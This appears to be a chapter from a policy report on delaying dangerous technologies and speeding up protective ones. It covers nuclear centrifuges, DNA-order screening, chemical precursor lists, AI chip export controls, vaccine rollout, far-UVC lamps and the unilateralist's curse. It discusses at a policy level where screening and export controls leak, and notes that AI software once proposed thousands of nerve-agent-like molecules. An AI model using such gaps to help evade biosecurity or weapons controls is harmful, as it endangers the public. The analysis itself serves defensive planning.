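*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that nearly any country can now build a basic gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine that enriches uranium, without foreign help. The design dates from the 1960s. Kemp draws on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries. He found that 14 countries succeeded with minimal resources, and that access to technology stopped being the main constraint in the 1970s and 1980s, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). MIT News reports that he also found today's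 policies would not have stopped those earlier programmes.

The two findings are compatible, because foreign help could have made a bomb quicker and easier to build even if some countries could have managed without it. But if Kemp is right, export controls can't be the main reason that only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Most of the others could probably build them and have chosen not to, because of alliances, treaties, the threat of sanctions or a lack of interest. A planner shouldn't expect export controls to hold back a group that has none of those reasons.

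The number of new nuclear powers has fallen over time. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* counts seven in the early Cold War and two in the late Cold War. From the end of the Cold War to 2014, one country acquired nuclear weapons and another gave them up. The study attributes the decline to great powers getting better at regulating the nuclear trade together, and predicts that more countries will acquire weapons as rivalry makes this cooperation harder. Ten new nuclear powers are too few to test this explanation against Kemp's, which emphasizes motives.

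Selling civilian technology under supervision may even help prevent weapons from spreading. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) accepts that a civilian nuclear programme makes a country more capable of building a bomb, but argues that it also makes other countries more likely to detect a secret weapons programme. A total embargo could therefore deprive inspectors of some of their best opportunities to see what a country is doing.

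### The Khan network

The main failure of these controls began with Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer who worked in the Netherlands for a supplier to the enrichment company Urenco. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and knowledge of who made the parts. Pakistan's agents then bought many of the parts in Europe, some before governments had put them on control lists. By 1978 Pakistan had enriched its first uranium.

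Khan later became a supplier himself. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) describes how the technology spread from the Netherlands to Pakistan and then to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Khan's network used middlemen and ordinary workshops in several countries, so many of the people making parts may not have known what they were for. In October 2003, Western governments diverted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and the network soon collapsed. The Institute for Science and International Security warned that Khan's customers might become suppliers too.

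Governments can be more dangerous suppliers than smugglers. At a discussion hosted by the think tank Carnegie (2010), Kroenig pointed out that states have more resources and expertise, and can undermine export controls from within.

Khan's customers also show how hard it is to estimate the delay. Pakistan first enriched uranium a little over two years after Khan returned. Iran bought designs and parts from the network in 1987 but didn't enrich uranium until about 1999, in small tests. Tighter export controls may explain part of the roughly ten-year difference, but Iran was also recovering from a war and didn't have Khan running its programme. Libya received parts for thousands of centrifuges but never enriched any uranium. It lacked the engineers to use them, and strong AI might have supplied much of the missing expertise.

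### How suppliers screen DNA orders

A biologist who needs a gene can send its sequence to a company and receive the DNA by post. Before making it, a careful supplier uses software to compare the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a worrying match, staff look into the customer, their institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. Gammack, writing as a supplier in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, says that these checks cost money and sometimes mean turning away business, so a company that skips them may win the order. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* explains that screening software can also miss dangerous orders and needs regular updates as AI improves.

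IFP counts about 200 companies that make gene-length DNA, of which 33 per cent are in China, 25 per cent in the United States and 11 per cent in the European Union. IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation, counts more than 700 companies in 81 countries, but it also includes resellers and makers of benchtop machines, which produce DNA in the customer's own laboratory.

The International Gene Synthesis Consortium has long said that its members, who screen orders voluntarily, have about 80 per cent of the world's gene-synthesis capacity. This figure overstates the protection because an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen, however small. The share of companies that screen is a better measure, and IFP thinks it is still too low to deter or stop a determined person.

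Its target for 2030 is for more than 80 per cent of companies to screen, and for 90 per cent of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, repeated the target in November. IFP argues that 80 per cent coverage can deter some attackers if they can't tell which companies screen, because any order then risks a visit from the police. In a model IFP developed with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande, raising coverage from 10 to 20 per cent achieves almost nothing, but the benefit grows quickly above 50 or 60 per cent.

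If an attacker chose a company at random and both targets were met, screening would have about a 72 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.9) of catching a single order. That might deter most people, but more than a quarter of dangerous orders would still get through. IFP supports its case with the example of LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2 per cent of cars had one. But car thieves have to take the risk repeatedly to make a living, while someone planning a single attack might accept it once.

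### What the law requires

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy on DNA screening. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy any synthetic DNA, or benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from federal grants for up to five years.

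The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and replaces one from 2024, which relied largely on suppliers vouching for themselves. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* notes that the president had ordered agencies in May 2025 to revise or replace that framework. The new policy doesn't cover privately funded buyers, and a later president could change it. The Stanford biologist Drew Endy warns in 王方's Chinese news report *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026) that NIST may also lack the money to do its part.

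Two bills in Congress could extend screening to all gene-synthesis providers. The Senate version would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make providers screen their orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act* calls screening a short-term "stopgap" while the government develops a broader system. California is considering a similar law.

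The European Union has no general screening requirement in force. The European Commission proposed one in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, which combines a regulation and a directive. National ministers agreed their position on the directive in June 2026, according to Euronews' *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive* (2026). But Austrian parliamentarians were still debating the package as a proposal in October, according to OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026). The United Kingdom issued voluntary guidance in 2024. By June 2026 its government had made mandatory screening a priority, according to IFP, but had not yet passed a law.

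*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules may lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening, even without a treaty, because they want to keep their American customers. IFP spoke to at least one German company that had already bought better screening software for this reason. The rules give suppliers a commercial reason to do something that otherwise mainly benefits the public, but they can't influence a company that has no American customers.

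Screening has taken a long time to deploy. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when researchers made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Companies had screening software within a few years. If the American policy keeps to its schedule, a verified requirement will take full effect 25 years after the poliovirus experiment, and only for federally funded buyers. IFP estimates that the cost of the genetic material for that experiment has meanwhile fallen from $300,000 to less than $1,000.

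Benchtop machines could eventually weaken the chokepoint further. IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* describes how these machines are improving, and proposes certifying their security and screening the chemicals they use. The best time to require locks on them is before most laboratories own one.

### Chemical precursors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sorts the chemicals it monitors into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemical weapons such as sarin and some of their immediate precursors, which have almost no peaceful use. A country may hold no more than a tonne of these in total, for purposes such as testing protective equipment. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with limited commercial uses, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in large quantities for products such as plastics and pesticides. Companies have to declare when they handle more than set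 amounts, and international inspectors visit some of their plants.

Members of the Australia Group, an informal group of 42 countries and the European Union, also require licences for exports of more than 80 chemical weapons precursors. The group first met in 1985, after investigators found that Western companies had supplied some of the ingredients for the chemical weapons Iraq had used against Iran. If one member refuses a sale, the others agree not to approve essentially the same sale without consulting it first. This makes it harder for a buyer refused by one country to buy from another.

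These controls came too late to stop Iraq, which continued to use chemical weapons until 1988. They would also have done little to stop Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that killed 13 people with sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, because it bought its chemicals inside Japan through companies it controlled. Its sarin was impure and its method of release was crude, which probably saved many lives. Both Iraq and Aum could make what they needed or buy it from an ordinary chemical industry. The delay from precursor controls is hard to estimate in years, so a planner shouldn't rely on a specific figure.

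The lists are also slow to change. In March 2018, attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England. The convention's members then added that family of chemicals to Schedule 1, but the change took effect 27 months after the attack. The convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, listed or not, but customs officers and exporters work mainly from lists.

### Advanced chips

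In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and the equipment for making them. It tightened the rules a year later, after Nvidia had designed slightly weaker chips to fit just inside the limits. These controls are a useful test because the supply of key equipment is unusually concentrated. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest chip patterns, and the Dutch government has kept them from China since 2019.

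These controls protect a long lead in chipmaking machines, a shorter one in chips and a still shorter one in AI models. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of an extreme-ultraviolet machine, but it had not made a working chip. The Chinese government hoped for working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Other countries have made commercial chips with such machines since 2019, so the lead would be 9 to 11 years. The lead in finished chips is about three years, since Huawei's main AI chip in 2025 was slower than one Nvidia had launched in 2022.

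The United States seems to lead China in AI models by months. AISI measured a lag of 4 to 7 months for open models in hacking ability, which is a rough guide to the US lead because most of the leading open models are Chinese. The United States put the Chinese company Z.ai on its export blacklist in January 2025, but the company still produced GLM-5.3.

Other evidence from 2026 suggests that the controls do have an effect. In January Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said a Chinese company had at most a 20 per cent chance of overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years. He said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power and left little for research. CAISI's low ratings of two Chinese models' hacking ability fit this view.

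None of this shows how large the lead would be without controls. Chinese companies might have been level by now, or almost as far behind for other reasons. They have also obtained restricted chips through smuggling, which the Center for a New American Security estimated at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024. Governments also loosen controls. In January 2026 the United States began to consider applications to sell China Nvidia's H200, a chip it had previously blocked.

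Falling costs are one reason a long lead in chips gives only a short lead in AI. If running a model of a given quality keeps getting about ten times cheaper each year, a country with a tenth of its rival's computing power could run the same kind of model at the same scale about a year later, and a country with a hundredth about two years later. Training a new model is a different problem, but developers also learn to train with less computing power and can copy published methods. A planner should therefore expect chip controls to delay a rival's comparable model by months, perhaps a year.

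### What strong AI changes

Someone who can't buy a controlled input can look for another supplier, make the input or find a way to do without it. The quickest of these determines how long the control lasts:

Delay = the shortest of (time to find another supplier, time to make the input, time to design around it)

Suppose these would take 2, 8 and 10 years. The delay is then two years, the shortest of the three. If inspectors used AI to find hidden suppliers, and a buyer's search for one took six years as a result, the delay would grow to six years. But if AI also cut the time needed to design around the input from ten years to one, the delay would be one year, and better inspection would no longer help.

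AI can quickly suggest alternatives to the materials on a control list. In 2022, researchers at a drug company reported that they had taken software designed to avoid toxic molecules and made it look for them instead. In less than six hours, it suggested 40,000 molecules that might be as dangerous as known nerve agents. The researchers made none of them, and many might not have worked, but officials could not have assessed that many candidates one by one.

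Strong AI could also weaken controls on centrifuges and benchtop machines by making them cheaper and teaching people to use them. But it could not find a way to build a nuclear bomb without suitable nuclear material. Chokepoints that depend on physical requirements like this one are likely to last longest, while those that depend on a scarce skill may disappear almost at once.

AI would also help inspectors. Khan's network relied on officials in different countries not comparing their records. An AI system could compare millions of customs forms and company registrations and detect that several small buyers shared an address, or that a bakery had ordered vacuum pumps. In DNA screening, IFP cites a study in which AI-assisted checks cost $1.18 per customer instead of $14.04 and were at least as accurate as human review. However, inspectors need access to records that companies and governments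 often refuse to share, while a smuggler can use AI to invent a convincing customer without anyone's agreement.

A control that delays a danger is useful only if someone uses the added time to work on protection. 王方 reports that Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, told Science that DNA screening is one tool among many and called for more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. In the earlier example, the danger takes 18 months to deploy and the protection needs a thousandfold increase in output. If factories could double output every two months, the protection would arrive 14 months after the danger without a control, but 10 months before it with a control that delayed the danger by two years. If output doubled only once a year, the protection would arrive seven and a half years too late even with the control.

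## Speeding up the technology that should come first

Governments can speed up a protective technology in several ways, most of which involve paying for a step before they know whether it will be needed.

| Means | Delay it removes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Buying in advance | Makers waiting until they are sure of demand | Money spent on a product that fails |
| Building factories before approval | Construction | An empty factory |
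| Running trial phases in parallel | Pauses between phases | A large trial of a useless or harmful product |
| Standing authorisation for a type of product | Repeated review of things regulators already know | A flaw shared by every product of that type |
| Stockpiles | Production | Expired stock |
| Requirements to install | Owners putting off a purchase that mostly benefits others | Cost, and resentment of the rule |

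A government can buy in advance by paying for development, or by promising to buy the product if it is approved. In July 2020 the United States agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of a Covid vaccine once regulators had authorised it. If the vaccine had failed, taxpayers would have owed nothing. But a small company with little cash can't build a factory with that promise, so it may need the money earlier.

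Building a factory early is worthwhile if

Chance of success × value of the time saved > chance of failure × cost of the factory

Suppose a factory costs $500 million, the product has a one-in-three chance of working, and having it six months sooner is worth $1 billion a month to the public. Building the factory before knowing whether the product works then has an expected public benefit of $2 billion, against an expected loss of about $330 million if the factory turns out not to be needed. A company that expected to earn only a tenth of the public benefit would not build early, because its own expected gain would be $200 million.

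Stockpiles need upkeep. When mpox reached the United States in 2022, the national stockpile had only about 2,400 usable doses of the newer smallpox vaccine, which also protects against mpox. According to The New York Times, some 20 million doses had expired.

### From sequence to authorisation

Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid virus in January 2020, and Moderna settled on its vaccine design within about two days. It gave the first volunteer a dose on 16 March. Britain began vaccinating the public on 8 December, 331 days after the sequence came out, according to the Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank. The FDA authorised Pfizer's vaccine three days later. *Operation Warp Speed* (2020), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, notes that developing a vaccine can take ten years or longer.

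Moderna could work this quickly because researchers had already spent years learning how to deliver mRNA and how to stabilise the spike protein of related viruses. A planner who wants a two-day design in an emergency has to fund that kind of research long beforehand.

The US government launched Operation Warp Speed in May 2020 to accelerate Covid vaccines. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) reports that the government had committed about $13 billion to vaccines by the end of 2020. The programme backed six candidates that used several methods. If each had an independent 30 per cent chance of success, there was an 88 per cent chance that at least one would work.

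The companies started large-scale production during the trials and ran the trial phases in parallel. Every company that had begun phase 3 by January 2021 did so before finishing phase 1. One told GAO that it reviewed its data before phase 3 in three weeks, when the review might normally have taken six months. At least half of the companies also began human trials before completing certain animal studies, and relied partly on results from earlier vaccines of the same type.

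| Part of the gap | How long it took for Covid | What made the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Design | About 2 days for Moderna | Earlier research |
| Human trials before authorisation | About 9 months | Money, parallel phases and high infection rates |
| Official review | 3 weeks for Pfizer | Emergency law and extra staff effort |
| First vaccination to 70 per cent coverage, richest quarter of countries | About 9 months | Advance purchase |
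| The same, poorest quarter | About 19 months, where it happened at all | Late supply, weak delivery and refusal |

Money could not remove all the production delays. The programme aimed to produce 300 million doses, but companies had released 63.7 million by the end of January 2021. Staff at one factory said they had waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that used to ship within a week. Too few plants could put vaccine into sterile vials. The government gave 18 supply contracts legal priority over other orders, sped up visas for technicians and asked the military to lend 16 quality-control staff. An earlier government could have prepared for most of these shortages without knowing which virus was coming.

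### Unequal supply and refusal

By the end of 2021, about 69 per cent of people in high-income countries had completed a first course of Covid-19 vaccine, compared with about 4 per cent in low-income countries. KFF, an American health research organisation, reported in *A Year of Vaccine Inequity* (2021) that 7 per cent of people in low-income countries had received at least one dose.

A year later, WHO's *Update on Global COVID-19 vaccination* (2023) reported full coverage of 75 per cent in high-income, 76 per cent in upper-middle-income, 60 per cent in lower-middle-income and 23 per cent in low-income countries.

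The poorest countries began vaccinating against COVID-19 not long after the richest. *Global disparities in the introduction, scale-up, and effectiveness evaluation of COVID-19 vaccines* (Pesce, Feikin and colleagues, 2025) divided 203 countries and territories into four groups by income. The median start date was 30 December 2020 in the richest group and 15 March 2021 in the poorest, only 75 days later.

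| Income group | Reached 40% coverage by end of 2021 | Reached 70% by June 2022 | Median days from start to 70%, where reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest quarter | 92% | 71% | 268 |
| Second | 77% | 37% | 384 |
| Third | 39% | 14% | 379 |
| Poorest quarter | 6% | 10% | 579 |

An adoption lag based on the date of arrival would have missed almost all of this inequality.

At first, low-income countries received few COVID-19 vaccine doses mainly because supply was short. Rich countries had reserved most of the early doses through advance purchase contracts, which sped up production but left other countries waiting. Ferranna (2023), in *Causes and costs of global COVID-19 vaccine inequity*, reports that by August 2021 manufacturers had delivered 1.6 billion doses to high-income countries (roughly 136 per 100 people) and 33 million to low-income ones (roughly 5 per 100). Export bans and a lack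 of factories made the shortage worse.

A much smaller transfer could have protected the people most likely to die. About 3 per cent of people in low-income countries are 65 or older, so giving each of them two doses would have taken about 41 million, less than 3 per cent of the doses high-income countries had received. A planner who can't cover everyone should work out whether protecting a smaller group would prevent most of the harm.

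Supply then stopped being the main limit on vaccination. *COVID-19 Mortality and Progress Toward Vaccinating Older Adults* (Wong, Brooks and colleagues) reports that global production was sufficient by late 2021, although *COVID-19 Vaccination Coverage* finds that Africa did not have enough doses for an effective rollout until early 2022. Yet at the end of 2022, the median low-income country had fully vaccinated only a third of its older adults.

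Late supply also seems to have weakened demand. Richer countries pledged 2.7 billion doses and had delivered 1.6 billion by August 2022, when demand for them had dried up, according to the campaign group ONE. Bruce Aylward of the World Health Organization told Health Policy Watch that many countries with low Covid vaccination coverage ran polio and measles campaigns well. He blamed the low coverage on months without shared vaccines, misinformation, and donated doses close to expiry.

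Politics and persuasion made a large difference even among poor countries. Tanzania's vaccination coverage rose from 2 to 50 per cent during 2022, after its president was vaccinated on television and health workers went out to find people, according to Gavi's *Which lower-income countries saw the biggest COVID-19 vaccination coverage gains in 2022?*. At the end of that year, 91 per cent of Cambodians had received at least one dose, compared with 0.2 per cent of Burundians, according to UN DESA's *COVID-19 vaccination in LDCs* (2022).

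People refused vaccines in rich countries too. In January 2022, when vaccine was plentiful across the United States, 65 per cent of people in counties that had voted for Joe Biden were fully vaccinated, compared with 52 per cent in counties that had voted for Donald Trump, according to a KFF analysis reposted by the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy (2022).

The virus was also changing. Pesce and colleagues estimate that in the richest group of countries, two doses of Pfizer's vaccine gave 94 per cent protection against severe disease from the Delta variant but 74 per cent against Omicron. Officials had set the 70 per cent target partly because they hoped to stop transmission, which new variants made unrealistic. Planners should expect the coverage needed against an evolving pathogen to rise during the rollout.

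### Cleaning the air

Cleaner indoor air could protect people from many airborne diseases, including ones nobody has identified yet. Ventilation replaces the air in a room, filters remove particles, and ultraviolet light disables microbes. Far-ultraviolet light, or far-UVC, has a wavelength of about 222 nanometres. The outermost layers of the skin and eyes absorb most of it, so people can stay in the room while the lamps are on. Older germicidal lamps use a longer wavelength and have to point away from people.

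Germicidal ultraviolet light has had a very long deployment gap. In 1941 William Wells and his colleagues compared schools near Philadelphia during a measles epidemic. About 13 per cent of susceptible pupils caught measles in schools with ultraviolet lamps, compared with 54 per cent in schools without them. Later trials elsewhere were disappointing, probably in part because children also infected one another on buses and at home. Few schools adopted the lamps.

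Far-UVC works well under test conditions. Eadie and colleagues (2022) found that five lamps cut live airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber by about 98 per cent. Evidence that ultraviolet light prevents illness in ordinary buildings is weaker. In a 2025 trial in Australian care homes, Shoubridge and colleagues put older-style germicidal lamps in shared areas and found about 9 per cent fewer respiratory infections, a difference that chance could explain. Residents could still infect one another in rooms without lamps.

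Installing the lamps in too few rooms would slow an outbreak without stopping it. If each infected person would infect three others, an outbreak shrinks only once transmission falls by more than two thirds. Lamps that stop 90 per cent of transmission in the rooms they cover would have to cover the rooms where about 74 per cent of transmission takes place. If they cover rooms that account for only 30 per cent, total transmission falls by 27 per cent and the outbreak keeps growing.

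In 2026 far-UVC lamps are on sale, but installing them is still voluntary almost everywhere. An American standards body for workplace safety raised its recommended exposure limits in 2022, which allows brighter lamps. Researchers are still studying long-term exposure and the ozone the lamps produce, which matters most in badly ventilated rooms. In 2023 ASHRAE, a society of building engineers, published a standard for air quality during outbreaks. Under this standard, a classroom needs roughly three times the usual minimum of clean air, and filters and ultraviolet light count towards the total. Building owners have to follow it only where a government or a contract requires it.

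The pace now depends mostly on demand. American commercial buildings have about 97 billion square feet of floor space, so installing one lamp for every 250 square feet would take nearly 400 million. Manufacturers have little reason to build factories on that scale when building owners may not buy the lamps. The owners would pay for them, but most of the benefit would go to visitors and the people those visitors would have infected.

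A legal requirement would help, but building codes usually apply only to new buildings and major renovations. If those made up 3 per cent of floor space each year, the requirement would take about 25 years to cover 74 per cent. Rules for existing buildings work faster but are still slow. In 2004 New York City required the owners of tall office buildings to install sprinklers throughout by 2019.

Governments could shorten this delay by ordering lamps in advance and adding the wiring whenever a ceiling is open for other work. They could also stockpile portable filters and reusable respirators, which need no installation, to protect essential workers in the meantime.

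### Safety and trust

The usual objection to speeding up a technology is that it reduces safety and, when something goes wrong, public trust. The FDA authorised the Covid vaccines after a median of two months' follow-up, whereas it typically expects at least six months for a full licence. According to GAO, the FDA says most vaccine side effects appear within six weeks.

Monitoring found rare problems fairly quickly. Within weeks, American officials detected severe allergic reactions at rates of about 11 per million doses of Pfizer's vaccine and 2.5 per million of Moderna's, mostly within 15 minutes of the injection. In April 2021 the United States paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine for ten days after six cases of an unusual clotting disorder among nearly 7 million doses, and it later restricted the vaccine's use. Oster and colleagues (2022) found about 106 cases of heart inflammation per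 million second doses of Pfizer's vaccine among boys aged 16 and 17.

A slower trial would probably have missed these reactions too, since extra months of follow-up don't add participants. Pfizer gave its vaccine to about 22,000 people in its main trial, very few of them teenage boys. The main safety risk of a faster trial is missing harms that take a long time to develop, and no such harm has emerged on a large scale from these vaccines.

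More people would also have died if the vaccines had been delayed, though estimates of how many deaths they prevented vary widely. Watson and colleagues (2022) calculated that the vaccines prevented 14.4 million Covid deaths in their first year, while Ioannidis and colleagues (2025) put the total at about 2.5 million by late 2024. Even the lower figure is far larger than the number of known deaths from rare reactions to the vaccines.

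The evidence on trust is more worrying. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who would take a Covid vaccine fell from 72 per cent in May 2020 to 51 per cent that September. More than three quarters worried more that approval would move too fast than too slowly. By February 2021, after the trial results were out, 69 per cent had been vaccinated or intended to be. ContagionLive describes a mid-2022 survey of 1,000 people in each of 23 countries. The survey's published results put vaccine acceptance at 79 per cent, up from 75 per cent a year earlier.

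Americans' confidence in medicine fell during the Covid-19 pandemic and in the years after it. Perlis and colleagues (2024) found that the share of American adults with a lot of trust in doctors and hospitals dropped from 72 per cent in April 2020 to 40 per cent in January 2024. Measles vaccination among American children starting school fell from about 95 per cent before the pandemic to 92.5 per cent in 2024–25. Nobody can say how much of this came from the speed of the Covid vaccines, since people were also angry about mandates, school closures and changing official advice, but speed may have contributed. A loss of trust could delay the next protective technology by more time than was saved in the last emergency.

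Governments can reduce this risk by publishing trial plans and data early, compensating injured people promptly, and giving officials who did not buy the product the power to stop its rollout. Separating these roles matters more when governments buy in advance, because a government that has already paid for 100 million doses has a reason to want favorable results.

### Arrangements to make before the invention

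If strong AI had designed Moderna's vaccine in two minutes, it would have saved about two of the 331 days. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends removing rules that would needlessly stop governments from using advanced AI. Using it could speed up trial planning, reviews and the search for scarce supplies. But somebody would still have to order the doses, and people would have to agree to take them.

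The Covid figures give a rough idea of the margin. Suppose a dangerous technology takes 18 months to deploy and AI designs a vaccine against it on the day it is invented. At the Covid pace, the richest quarter of countries would reach 70 per cent coverage after about 20 months, 2 months too late, and the poorest quarter after about 33 months, 15 months too late. These figures count only the countries that reached 70 per cent. CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccine development, wants to cut the time from identifying a virus to having a vaccine ready for use to 100 days. If that target were met and the later steps took as long as they did for Covid, the richest quarter would reach 70 per cent about 6 months before the dangerous technology was deployed, and the poorest quarter about 7 months after.

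Developing a vaccine in even 100 days might be difficult for an engineered disease. Covid vaccine trials could finish quickly because so many people were catching the virus, but nobody can run the same kind of trial on a disease that isn't spreading. Regulators would have to agree beforehand on what animal results or antibody levels would be enough to authorise a vaccine. They already let makers of flu vaccines change the strain each year without a new trial of whether the vaccine prevents illness. A similar standing authorisation for other well-tested types of vaccine could save months, provided regulators could suspend it if a fault appeared.

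Purchase contracts can also include triggers. A government could pay a factory to stay ready and commit to placing an order as soon as inspectors confirm that a specified danger has become possible. Poorer countries need the same kind of contract, with a reserved share of output and money for delivery, or they will again be supplied last.

These arrangements have to survive changes of government. In August 2025 the US health department announced that it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million, less than five years after the first mRNA vaccine was authorised. Such a reversal would do less damage if contracts compensated suppliers for cancellation and factories were spread across several countries.

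## Keeping the order when others deploy first

An order of deployment can fail even if every government that agreed to it keeps its word, because someone outside the agreement may deploy first. If a danger crosses borders, the delay that protects people is the shortest one among all the actors able to deploy:

Effective delay = the shortest of (first actor's delay, second actor's delay, and so on)

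Suppose 19 countries hold back a technology for ten years and a twentieth holds it back for six months. The average delay is about nine and a half years, but the world's effective delay is only six months. Nobody would be any safer if the 19 doubled their delay, but the effective delay would be four times as long if the twentieth agreed to wait two years.

### The unilateralist's curse

Well-meaning actors can break an order by mistake. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical case in which any of the twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, and the result affects everyone. The nation that acts is the one with the most favourable estimate, which is probably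 too high. Auctions have a similar problem. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains that the winner may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

If N actors each have an independent chance p of wrongly going ahead with a harmful project, the chance that at least one of them does so is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If 20 actors each have a 5 per cent chance of deciding wrongly, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. It is 23 per cent with five actors and 92 per cent with fifty. None of them has to be selfish or careless for this to happen.

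The curse is worst when the harm is debatable. In the model, p depends on how harmful the project is compared with the typical error (the standard deviation) in people's estimates. If the harm equals one typical error, each actor has about a 16 per cent chance of misjudging it, and the chance that at least one of four actors goes ahead is about 50 per cent. If the harm is three times the typical error, the chance that at least one of twenty actors goes ahead is less than 3 per cent. Well-meaning people are therefore unlikely to deploy a plainly catastrophic technology, but the model doesn't cover people who want the catastrophe.

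The 64 per cent figure also assumes that the actors make their mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same evidence and always made the same mistakes, the chance would stay at 5 per cent however many actors there were. Most real cases probably lie in between. Suppose half of each actor's 5 per cent risk comes from a mistake that all twenty would share, and the other half from mistakes of its own. The chance that someone wrongly goes ahead is then about 42 per cent. If governments all took advice from the same AI model, their mistakes would become more alike. Fewer would go ahead alone, but when the model was wrong, there might be nobody left to object.

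Actors also differ in how likely they are to go ahead. If 19 of them each have a 1 per cent chance and one has a 50 per cent chance, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 59 per cent, and most of that comes from the one actor. A planner would achieve much more by persuading that actor to wait than by making the other 19 more careful.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. Actors can share their data and reasoning before they decide, but sharing may be unsafe if the information is dangerous, and people often still disagree afterwards. An actor who can't consult the others can consider what it would mean if they had all rejected the project, and so require stronger evidence before acting. Actors can also leave the decision to a law, a vote or one member of the group, whatever they privately believe.

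A majority vote works extremely well if mistakes are independent. If twenty actors each have a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that eleven or more are wrong is less than one in a billion. But in the example with a shared mistake, a vote could not bring the risk below 2.5 per cent, because everyone would make the same mistake when voting. A vote also binds only those who accept it. The 2016 paper describes a group of five nations, one of which wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. Obeying national law doesn't solve the problem either, because the country with the most favourable view of a project is the most likely to allow it.

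The unilateralist's curse also applies when one actor can block something good. If a deployment agreement needed ratification by all twenty governments, and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly refusing, it would fail 64 per cent of the time. An agreement that needed only fifteen ratifications would be much more likely to take effect, but as many as five countries might stay outside it, and the actual length of the delay would then depend on them.

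Bostrom and colleagues concede that people who defied their peers have often done good. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most of his colleagues with access presumably thought he shouldn't. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have discouraged independent action too much for other reasons.

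The historical record is a good reason not to require a vote on every new idea, but it is weaker evidence about technologies that nobody can withdraw once they are released. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia for hunting, saying that a few could do little harm. They overran large areas of farmland, including the land of people who had never released any.

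### Edited embryos, offshore clinics and reflective particles

In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, twin girls whose embryos he had altered to make them resistant to HIV. A third child followed. China imprisoned him for three years, but he has since returned to research. According to Vesti.bg's *Китайският д-р Франкенщайн*, a summary of a New York Times report from January 2026, he was living in a government-backed research centre near Beijing, and a sponsor he wouldn't name was paying for his flat there. The authorities had taken his passport. He said he now edited genes only in mice, and that a government-funded academy had offered him a job.

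He Jiankui's experiment ended the delay before the first use of embryo editing, but general use did not follow. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes Origin Genomics, a New York company that was still testing its tools on donated embryos and cells in September. Its chief executive, Cathy Tie, hopes to persuade Congress to lift a ban that stops the FDA from considering trials with edited embryos. The legal scholar Alta Charo told NPR that she feared "genome-editing tourism", with clinics opening where the rules are looser.

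That kind of tourism already exists for other gene therapies. Próspera, a privately run city on the Honduran island of Roatán, sets many of its own rules. The American company Minicircle set up a clinical site there in 2021 (Fattorini, 2025, *In a Honduran city, biotechs create gene therapy cocktails to fight aging*). *Unregulated gene therapy for longevity to launch* (Flook, 2026) reports that Minicircle had opened a waiting list for a treatment meant to raise levels of klotho, a protein involved in ageing. It planned to offer the treatment during 2026 in Honduras, the Bahamas or Panama, without approval from any major regulator and before any rigorous trial.

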